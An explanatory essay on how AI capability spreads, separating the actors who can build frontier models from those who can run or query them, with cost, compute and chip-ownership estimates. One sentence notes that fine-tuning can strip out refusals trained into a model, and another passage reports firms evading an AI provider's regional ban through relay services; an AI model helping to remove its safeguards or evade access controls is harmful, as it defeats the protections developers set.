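# Building Advanced AI and Using It: Two Measures of How AI Capability Spreads

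## What is the difference between building advanced AI and using it?

The diffusion of AI capability is its spread from the developer that first achieves it to other companies, governments and individuals. It happens when more organisations become able to train a model as good as the best in existence, or when more people become able to use a model that somebody else has trained, whether by querying it, adapting it, or running a copy on their own machines. The two can change at different speeds, and even in opposite directions. For example, export controls on AI chips may make training harder in a country in the same month that a company releases a strong model for anyone there to download. If a forecast gives a single number for "diffusion", readers can't tell which of the two has grown.

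The models discussed here are general-purpose, meaning they can write prose and software, answer questions on many subjects and operate a computer. A frontier model is one whose capability is at or near the highest anyone has reached by a given date.

### From training data to a running model

Such a model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine what the model does with any input. They are set by training rather than by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, describes the process in stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it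 makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does slightly better. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, people show the model good answers and reward it for outputs that human judges prefer or that a program finds correct, such as the solution to a sum. Assembling the data, staff and computing power to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

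Building an advanced AI model produces a file of numbers called weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of one such model in July 2026. Its documentation page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which the model uses 104 billion at each step. At four bits each, the weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive.

Running the model is harder than storing it. During inference, the engineers' term for running a model, the computer passes the user's input through the weights and produces an output piece by piece. The weights don't change, but the machine must keep them in fast memory the whole time. Dell's copy of Moonshot's page lists one compatible Dell machine, a data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips.

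Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights. It briefly resumes training on a much smaller set of examples to shift the model's behaviour. A hospital might use radiological images, and a law firm might use its past drafts. The same procedure can remove refusals that the developer trained into the model.

### Levels of access

Outsiders can have different levels of access to a model. Five are relevant here, in increasing order of what they let an outsider do.

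1. **Using a product.** The actor types into a chat window or an app. The developer chooses the model behind it and can filter what goes in and what comes out.
2. **Querying through a programming interface (an API).** The actor's own software sends requests to the developer's machines, so the actor can build a product on top of the model or put a million questions to it overnight.
3. **Fine-tuning through the developer's interface.** The actor supplies examples. The developer runs the extra training and hosts the altered copy, and the actor never receives the weights.
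4. **Holding the weights.** The actor can run, copy, study and alter the model without asking anyone.
5. **Training a comparable model from scratch.**

Up to the third level, the developer can monitor how its model is used and stop that use. Crouse (2025) recounts in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, cut off the coding-tool firm Windsurf's API access in 2025 after rumours that OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, might buy Windsurf. A developer cannot do this once it has published a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues observe that hosting sites can take the file down, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on.

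Published scales of openness end before the fifth level. Irene Solaiman's 2023 gradient, reproduced in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), has six steps: fully closed, staged access (release to selected users first), hosted access, API access, downloadable weights and fully open. The scale in the *International AI Safety Report* has seven. At its open end, the developer releases its training data and code along with the weights, which would help someone trying to build advanced AI. But these scales rank what a developer releases, while the ability to build consists of an actor's own chips, staff, data and know-how, and no release provides all of these.

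### Three counts

Three counts describe how far a capability level *c*, defined by a task or test score, has spread by date *t*.

- **Q(c, t)** is the number of actors who can query a model of at least level *c*, at any of the levels of access above.
- **R(c, t)** is the number who can run such a model on machines they control and alter its weights.
- **B(c, t)** is the number who can build one, meaning that they can train it without another developer's weights.

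An actor may be a person, a company or a state, as long as each comparison uses only one of these. All three counts concern ability. Adoption, the number of people or firms that actually use AI, is a different quantity and can lag far behind Q.

R is also smaller than the number of people who could download a model's weights. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), most nations and organisations can neither train nor host frontier models, and in practice must choose between running limited models on conventional servers and sending their data to an outside provider. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, includes the same point in a mathematical model of when a developer should release its weights. In that model, the delay between obtaining the weights and being able to use them effectively varies by actor.

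Which organisations belong to R depends heavily on how *c* is set. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Moonshot AI reports a score of 93.5 for Kimi K3 and 92.6 for Claude Fable 5, a closed model (one that outsiders can reach only through an interface its developer controls). On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions, the scores without tools are 43.5 and 53.3. If *c* means "at least 92 on GPQA Diamond", the July release added to R every organisation with suitable servers that did not already have such a model, but if *c* means "above 50 on Humanity's Last Exam", it added none. Commey makes a similar distinction that matters more for security. One model can be an adequate substitute for another at finding software vulnerabilities but not at carrying out an intrusion unaided.

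Usually B ≤ R ≤ Q. A developer that has trained a model holds its weights, so it can also run and alter the model, and anyone who can run a model can ask it questions. But most customers of an AI company will never have access to its weights, and most organisations that download weights could not have produced them.

The ordering depends on the convention that an actor's own model counts and that a builder has finished building. Training takes months, and a company with the chips and staff to reach level *c* already belongs in B while its training run is under way. If the only finished models at that level belong to rivals that refuse to give it access, the company is in neither R nor Q until the run ends.

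Refusals of this kind do happen. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's regional ban to any firm more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in places such as China, wherever the firm operates. A month earlier, Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, and it objected that OpenAI's engineers were using its coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Crouse reports that OpenAI said it was only benchmarking, which is standard in the industry, and that Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. If Q counts who could use Claude for ordinary work, it no longer included OpenAI, even though OpenAI could build frontier models.

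Formal bans can also exclude fewer actors than they appear to. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban* reports that some Chinese firms still reach Claude, and that Anthropic has been targeting "transfer station" services, which relay requests through overseas accounts, partly by checking the time zone on users' computers. An analyst who based Q on the terms of service would omit these firms, while one who could see the traffic would include them.

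### A fixed level or a moving frontier

Anyone measuring the spread must also decide whether *c* stays fixed over time. If it is fixed at, for example, the level of the best model of 2024, all three counts will tend to rise. If *c* instead moves with the frontier, so that it always matches the best model available at the time, the number of builders may stay at a handful indefinitely.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both can be true at once. Let *i* be the money an actor spends on training compute, the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Hardware converts the money into a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms convert the operations into performance *p*:

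*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Over time, chips deliver more operations per dollar and algorithms get more out of each operation. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which benefits the biggest spender too. In their illustration, a large investor is the first to reach some capability X, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and an individual eventually does too, by which time the large investor's models are well past X.

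So B(X, *t*) rises from one to many while the field still has a single leader. Tasks with a maximum possible score are an exception, because followers catch up once the leader has almost nothing to gain from further spending. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

This reasoning applies only to B. Pilz and colleagues start by assuming that actors have only the models they train themselves, then acknowledge that actors can also get models through APIs, published weights and theft. Through those routes, Q and R can reach a given level long before B does. Q can even keep pace with the frontier, since when a developer opens its newest model to the public, Q at that level grows from the developer's own staff to millions of people in a day. R at the frontier usually includes only a few leading developers, because the best open-weight models,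 which anyone can download, have tended to trail the best closed ones.

### Diffusion as the acquisition of artefacts

Ben Cottier's definition of diffusion covers both building and using AI. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his series of case studies for Rethink Priorities, defines diffusion as an actor acquiring an artefact of AI research and development, such as a trained model, code, a dataset or an algorithmic insight. Someone who downloads a set of weights has acquired an artefact, which may raise R by one. Learning how a leading laboratory keeps a large training run from failing also counts as acquiring an artefact, but it may raise B instead.

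Cottier's mechanisms of diffusion also fall on both sides of the distinction between building and using. In open publication, the original developer makes the artefact public. In replication, another actor trains a new model with the same architecture from random starting weights and gets within 2% of the original's performance. Cottier found that only well-funded companies and their partners had developed models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, while hundreds to thousands of people could run one. Querying a model through an API doesn't fit his definition of diffusion as well, because the customer acquires answers and, strictly speaking, no artefact. Q can therefore grow enormously with hardly any diffusion in Cottier's sense.

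Adding the routes together is sometimes right. Commey assigns each group of actors a single rate at which it obtains an adequate substitute for a model that its developer withholds. The rate sums independent development, theft, leaks, distillation (training one model on another's outputs), access through intermediaries and releases by competitors. At the baseline rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, the expected wait is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. That is the right figure for estimating how long withholding a model delays an attacker. But it is the same whether the attackers learned to train models or bought somebody's login, and a provider can undo the spread by closing accounts only in the second case.

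### One release, three counts

According to Commey, Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Q therefore rose before R. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* reported that the release of the weights let users download the model for free, fine-tune it and deploy it themselves.

Suppose that four companies can train a model at level *c*, so B is 4. All four sell access but keep their weights to themselves, so R is also 4. Two million organisations hold accounts with them, so Q is about two million. Then one of the four publishes its weights, and 3,000 universities, firms and public agencies have servers that can run the model. R rises from 4 to 3,004. Q grows slightly, by the number of those organisations that the sellers had been turning away. B is still 4, because the release gave nobody the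 chips or engineers needed to train such a model. When the four companies train a better model next year, the 3,000 will have to wait for one of them to publish its weights before they can run it themselves.

About 750 times as many people now hold the weights as before, but the number of builders hasn't changed. Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on whether each risk tracks the number of holders or the number of builders. The answer may differ for misuse, a race between developers, loss of control over AI systems, and the concentration of power.

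## Why can many actors use a model that few can build?

Training a model is a very large one-time cost, which the developer must pay in full before there is a model to use. Running the finished model then costs a little for each answer, so actors who can't raise the money to build one can still use it, paying only for the answers they want, however few.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, writes out the arithmetic in an appendix to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research non-profit of that name. He approximates the total compute that a model uses over its lifetime as

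*C* ≈ *ND* + *P* + *dNI*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the pre-training data, and *P* is the compute for post-training. The number of questions people ask the model is *d*, and *I* is the number of tokens it generates for each. The formula drops constant factors, so it gives only rough magnitudes. For a GPT-4-class model (GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model of 2023), Ord takes *N* = 10¹², *D* = 10¹³ and *I* = 10³. Pre-training then uses 10²⁵ units of compute and one answer uses 10¹⁵, a ten-billionth as much. If the pre-training cost $100 million, an answer would cost about a cent at the same rate.

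Ten billion answers would cost as much as the pre-training did, and Ord reports that commercial frontier models apparently use more compute in deployment than in training. Running a model is therefore expensive in total, but each customer pays only for their own answers. Nobody can split a training run that way, because a company that can afford only a tenth of one ends up with a weaker model.

Running a private copy falls between the two. The actor has to pay for a server large enough to hold the model's weights, even if it asks only a few questions, but it can rent that server by the hour.

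### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities give figures for both the builders and the users of one generation of models. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. It kept the weights private and sold access through an API. Cottier traced the history of GPT-3 and eight similar models. He called seven of the nine "GPT-3-like", meaning that they were similar enough in design and capability and used at least 10²³ operations of training compute. He spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly in 2022, using public sources and consulting some 30 experts, 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. For each model he estimated the date, the training compute and its cost, the size of the core team, and how the model compared with GPT-3. Many of the estimates have ranges that span a factor of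 ten.

DeepMind, a laboratory belonging to Google's parent company, had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months. It finished the model, Gopher, in December 2020 and described it publicly a year later. Outsiders waited much longer for a copy of anything comparable. Meta's OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, appeared in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and scored about two percentage points lower on average across 14 tests. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. By Cottier's count, other developers had by then trained nine GPT-3-like models and had made none of the weights widely accessible.

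The number of builders began to rise well before the number of outsiders who could run a copy. Outsiders needed a builder to publish a model, and for almost two years nobody did. After Meta gave outsiders access to OPT-175B, those with access soon outnumbered everyone who had ever built a model of that kind.

Cottier estimated what the original and the replica cost, with 90% ranges:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
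|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Compute for the whole project | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Part of the sevenfold drop in the cost of the final run came from better chips, since Meta's could be up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Each project cost about four times as much in total as its final run, because developers also pay for preliminary experiments and failed runs. Counting only the cost of the final run therefore overestimates how many actors can build a model.

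Skill can partly make up for a smaller budget. Cottier thought that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3, because the budget would allow almost no failed attempts. With $10 million, a team of about four could do it if they had a combined two years' experience training models with at least a billion weights.

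Cottier was 85% confident that only well-funded companies (more than $10 million in capital) and their partners had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model within two years of GPT-3's publication. His estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could run one was rougher. For BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download from mid-2022, his central estimate was 5,000 people. He scaled up the number of US computer science graduates to the world's population, took the top 1%, and assumed that 1% of those knew enough machine learning. This method is guesswork, and his 90% range ran from 100 to 45,000. One reader, who had got a 120-billion-weight model running in about five hours for $10, replied that the figure looked far too low.

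Using BLOOM was cheap as well. Running one copy for a day cost about $240 and produced 150 million English words, for which OpenAI would have charged $4,000 through its API. For larger uses, Cottier estimated that producing text equal to 1% of all tweets for a year would take about $160,000 of compute, and helping a million programmers write code would take about $2 million. From these figures he estimated that the largest viable deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost $2.6 million in compute, or 20% of the cost of developing one. The 90% range for that share was 10% to 68%, and near the top of the range, an actor who could afford the largest deployment could nearly afford to build the model.

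In February 2023 Cottier revised the view behind the 20% figure, writing that he had greatly underestimated how large deployments could get and that companies spend much more compute on running the most commercially successful models than on developing them. He cited Facebook, which split its power capacity for AI roughly 10:20:70 between experiments, training and inference. He still thought that development was the greater barrier, because an actor must find all the money for training up front, while it can expand a deployment gradually and pay for it out of revenue. This seems right, and it explains the gap between builders and users better than the 20% figure did. Running a model for oneself can cost $240, even if running it for everyone costs five times as much as training it did.

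Counting finished models may also understate how many actors could build one. Cottier recorded that EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had tried to replicate GPT-3 and had not succeeded. The objection is that EleutherAI could have built such a model but chose not to. If so, the count leaves out a capable actor, and perhaps others. Cottier also concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power for a GPT-3-like model, and lacked only the insight that it would be so useful, which GPT-3's publication supplied. So between June and November 2020, only OpenAI had a finished model of this class, but at least three organisations could have trained one.

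The correction probably adds only a few actors. Compute was the main obstacle in Cottier's cases, followed by expertise. Both were scarce in 2020, so the true number of actors able to build a model was probably far below the thousands who could run BLOOM.

### When a better answer takes more computing

The models in Cottier's study began their answers straight away. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it replies and does better the longer it works. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this could change how much it matters who holds a model's weights. Citing earlier research, he says that ten times as much inference compute helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

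His argument depends on where developers use the extra inference. Suppose first that they use it at deployment, on each answer, while pre-training stays about the same size. If answers become 100 times longer, *I* in the formula above rises from 10³ to 10⁵, and ten billion answers use 10²⁷ units of compute, a hundred times the pre-training. An actor who downloads or steals the weights avoids the pre-training compute. For an actor serving ten billion answers, that saves half of the total compute if the answers are short, but only about 1% if they are long. Free weights are therefore much less valuable to anyone who wants to run a model at the scale of a commercial service, and the advantage passes to whoever has the chips.

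An actor with 1,000 hard questions, however, would use 10²⁰ units to answer them at the longer length. That is a hundred-thousandth of the pre-training compute, so having the weights still saves this actor nearly all the compute. Longer reasoning may also help, since it can lift a weaker model that the actor already has to the level it needs. Ord makes this point about information for chemical or biological weapons, where a few good answers might be enough. In the version Forethought published in February 2025, he wrote without qualification that inference scaling would reduce the value of securing weights. By October he had changed this to "somewhat" reduce, and the exception for small numbers of tasks seems a good reason for the softer wording.

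Scaling inference compute at deployment would also restrict use of the newest models. A developer that has just finished training a model can use the same chips to run copies of it. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, those chips can handle 1% as many tasks. Users with more money can then get better answers from the same model, and by 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute.

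Developers can instead do the extra inference during training. They let a model reason at length, keep the best results, and train a new model to produce them directly. DeepMind used a similar method for its Go program AlphaGo Zero. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and repeated the cycle for 40 days. With search, the final program had an Elo rating (the scale used to rank Go and chess players) of 5,185, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without search, the network needed very little computation to choose a move and still rated 3,055, roughly the level of a professional.

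If language models improve this way, building them gets harder but using them doesn't, because the extra spending goes into *P*, which the developer pays once, and the cost per answer stays the same. Holding the weights would then be even more valuable. Ord doubts that the full cycle will work as well for language models as for Go, and as of October 2025 he knew of no laboratory that had managed it. Still, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for Grok 4 as on pre-training, so at least one developer was already making this part of the fixed cost much larger. In practice companies do both, and Ord expects that to continue.

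### A falling price and a rising one

Heavy use is expensive in Ord's deployment case. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay of his, accepts that the costs are real but disputes that they last. Costs fall as developers train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason in fewer words, and buy better chips. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with about 5 million tokens. Each token cost more, but the total cost was roughly a third as much. If costs fall tenfold a year, work that costs $50,000 in inference when a model first manages it will cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

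Epoch AI has since measured the trend more carefully. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Costs fall 75-fold a year when a score is new, but the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive.

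All these figures are for a fixed level of capability. The price of the best available performance has been rising. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of running models on three tests from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens they used by the lowest market price. Reaching a given score became five to ten times cheaper each year, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. The second range is rough because the paper's regressions include only five to seven record-holders per test.

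A calculation shows how the two trends fit together. Suppose a task on the best model of year 0 costs $1. Suppose also that the price of that level of performance falls 13-fold a year, ignoring the slowdown, and that the price of a task on the newest best model rises 3-fold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

| Year | One task at the year-0 level | One task on the best model of that year | Tasks at the year-0 level for $1,000 | Tasks on the best model for $1,000 |
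|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | $0.077 | $3.00 | 13,000 | 333 |
| 2 | $0.0059 | $9.00 | 169,000 | 111 |

After two years, $1,000 buys 169 times as much work at the old level and about a ninth as much at the new one. The best model of year 1 also gets cheaper, falling from $3 to 23 cents a task by year 2, but by then a better model exists. Epoch AI's figures describe the change down the second column, while Ord worries about the change down the third.

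Estimates of how steep the first trend is vary considerably. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half, which is far less than a factor of 13. Some of the gap must come from the choice of models. Roodman tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the wider market, including models that are poor value. Gundlach and colleagues also found a slower fall, by a factor of almost two, when they included models that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The choice of tests matters as well. When Zhu left out benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, the index moved by 0.49 log points a year. Epoch AI also concedes that small models trained to imitate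 large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

Zhu's other result, on the price per completed task, is closer to what customers experience. That price stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. A customer who keeps upgrading therefore gets little of the 13-fold saving.

An agent may also cost more because it is doing a longer task. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that the well-known graphs of how long a task AI agents can complete leave out what the agents cost. That omission matters, but an agent that does a job ten times as long for ten times as much money is still as good a value compared with a human doing the same job. For the purposes of this section, agents become harder to afford only if their cost rises relative to what a human would be paid for the same work, or if the buyer can't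 raise the larger sum at all.

For a fixed level of capability, then, the gap Cottier found between builders and users remains, and the number of users grows quickly. In 2025 the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, so a capability that had needed a data centre could run on a home computer within about a year.

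Gundlach and colleagues warn, however, that if the cost of running the best models keeps rising, access may narrow to people and organisations with large budgets. Chips could limit use even for those who can pay. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold over a year. If the computing needed for each frontier task grows faster, developers will be able to serve fewer such tasks each year. A student who can afford one question to the best model and a bank that can afford a million both count as able to use it, so counting users does not show how rising prices widen the gap between them.

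## Who can build frontier models, and does cheaper training add to their number?

Cheaper training lets more developers build models at any fixed level of capability, but it may not let more of them reach the frontier, because the leading developers keep advancing it. How far the others trail depends on how fast training costs fall and how fast the leaders raise their budgets.

### Three budgets and one capability

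Some invented numbers show how the access effect and the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe work against each other. Suppose that training a model with capability X costs $1 billion today. Three developers have training budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million, and these budgets never change. The richest developer can build X at once, while the others must wait for the price to come down to what they have. If the price falls by a factor of *r* each year, a developer whose budget is *K* times too small waits *t* years, where

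*t* = ln *K* / ln *r*

| Yearly fall in price | Wait for the $100M developer | Wait for the $10M developer |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 6.7 months | 13.5 months |

When the $100 million developer reaches X, the $1 billion developer can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. Both can now build X, but only the $1 billion developer can build a frontier model. A faster fall in price shortens the follower's lag from about two years to about seven months, but never to zero.

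Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and that most of the growth came from the largest spenders. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), investment in the hardware for the largest training run has grown about 3-fold a year. If the $1 billion developer triples its budget every year and the others keep theirs fixed, the lag grows by ln 3 / ln *r* years each year. The $100 million developer then falls another year behind every year if the price falls 3-fold a year, and another 3.2 months behind if it falls 60-fold. So a follower needs a growing budget to keep its lag behind the leader constant.

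The example also assumes that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time. In practice, leading developers employ many of the researchers who find better algorithms, and they publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Better algorithms now reach other developers mainly when staff change jobs, details leak, or somebody else has the same idea. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which their own teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. Each developer therefore has its own *f*ₐ (algorithms) and *f*ₕ (hardware) in the formula *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), and the leaders' are better.

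The waits in the table apply only to building X. If the price of training X fell 3-fold a year, the $10 million developer would have to wait 4.2 years to train it, but could pay to use it through an API as soon as the richest developer started selling access.

### How fast does training get cheaper?

Older evidence points to a fall of between 3-fold and 4-fold a year in the cost of training a model to a given performance. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips' operations per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a 1.4-fold gain each year. Better algorithms for image recognition halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year. Together, these amount to a 3.6-fold gain each year. The fall in cost for Pilz and colleagues' ImageNet classifier works out at about 3.8-fold a year. For language models, the company Mosaic reported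 in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price of two years earlier, a fall of 3.2-fold a year. The standard estimate for pre-training language models, based on data from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 3-fold a year.

Estimates for 2023 to 2025 are far higher, at roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year for compute alone. They come from fitting a line through the models that reached a chosen benchmark score with less training compute than any earlier model had. Unlike the 3-fold figure, they include gains from post-training, such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers.

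A weakness of this method is that a single model can set the slope, as Epoch AI's published scores and compute estimates show. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from China's DeepSeek, scored 149.7 the following April. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and DeepSeek's model 9.7 × 10²⁴, about a seventh as many. A seven-fold fall in eight and a half months is equivalent to about 15-fold a year. But starting from xAI's Grok 4, which scored 147.1 in July 2025 after an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, gives about 145-fold a year. Grok 4 used a great deal of compute for its score, which makes any later model that matched it look unusually efficient. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

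There are other reasons to lower the high estimates. Developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, which would make them look more capable than they are. Reasoning models also shift some of the cost from training to use, so a model that was cheap to train may be expensive to run. Even so, 3-fold looks too low for the period since 2023, because it leaves out post-training entirely. A rate above 10-fold seems more likely, though the evidence does not rule out one several times higher or lower.

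That rate describes how quickly followers reach a level that somebody has already reached. Leaders' own efficiency may not improve as fast, because followers have advantages that the first developer lacks. They know that the capability is attainable, can often work out roughly how the leader did it, and may train on the leader's outputs. The example above uses the same *r* for the access effect and the performance effect, but if the rate is higher for followers than for leaders, followers will close part of the gap. They can't overtake the leader through these advantages, which depend on having a developer ahead to copy.

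### Counting models above a compute threshold

Laws have made training compute a common measure of AI models. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI made similar projections and added a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

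| Forecast | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | Models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Kumar and Manning | New models each year within ten-fold of the largest run | 14–16 | 6–35 |
| Epoch AI | Models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | about 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
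| Epoch AI | New models within ten-fold of the largest run in 2030 | 11 | 3–56 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from one scenario to the other. In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶, so both forecasts show the totals growing several times over. The number of new models within ten-fold of the largest run barely changes. The access and performance effects would produce this pattern, but the forecasts are weaker evidence for it than they look, because both extrapolate from how developers have divided compute among models in the past.

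These figures are counts of models, and one developer can release several. OpenAI alone released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between August 2025 and April 2026. Epoch AI tries to limit double counting by treating a base model and its post-trained versions as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it count once. But a company that does two large training runs still counts twice. If every developer near the frontier did two such runs a year, 14 to 16 models would mean seven or eight developers.

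Kumar and Manning's closest measure of the number of builders is the share of the year's training compute that goes into the largest single model, which is an input to their forecast. If that model uses half of the total, at most two developers can have trained one of its size. If it uses 5%, at most 20 can have. The share has varied widely. In their data, GPT-3 used 46% of the 2020 total, and the largest model of 2022 used 15%. They assume that shares will tend to be lower in future because they expect more developers to compete at the largest scale. Citing their results as evidence that the number of builders will grow would therefore be circular, because the forecast assumes that growth.

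Compute is also only a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, falls just under the EU's threshold, but it scored about the same as GPT-5. Grok 4 used some 50 times as much compute and scored slightly lower. A threshold can therefore leave out a developer that matches last year's frontier with less compute. Both forecasts also miss some models because they rely on a database that includes only notable ones. When Epoch AI wrote, at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ operations, but only 156 of them counted as notable. Most of the missing models are far below the frontier, so the gap affects counts at the low thresholds much more than a count of frontier developers.

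### Counting chips

Another approach is to ask who has the computing power to train such models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
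| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (xAI, now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These central estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' share is 38% in the first case and 51% in the second. Using slightly earlier figures, Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half.

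OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and their share is likely to rise. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4-fold a year and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's had been growing about 3-fold. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies began with 20% and their compute kept growing a third faster than everyone else's, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips, which would make it hard for frontier developers to keep extending their lead at the present rate.

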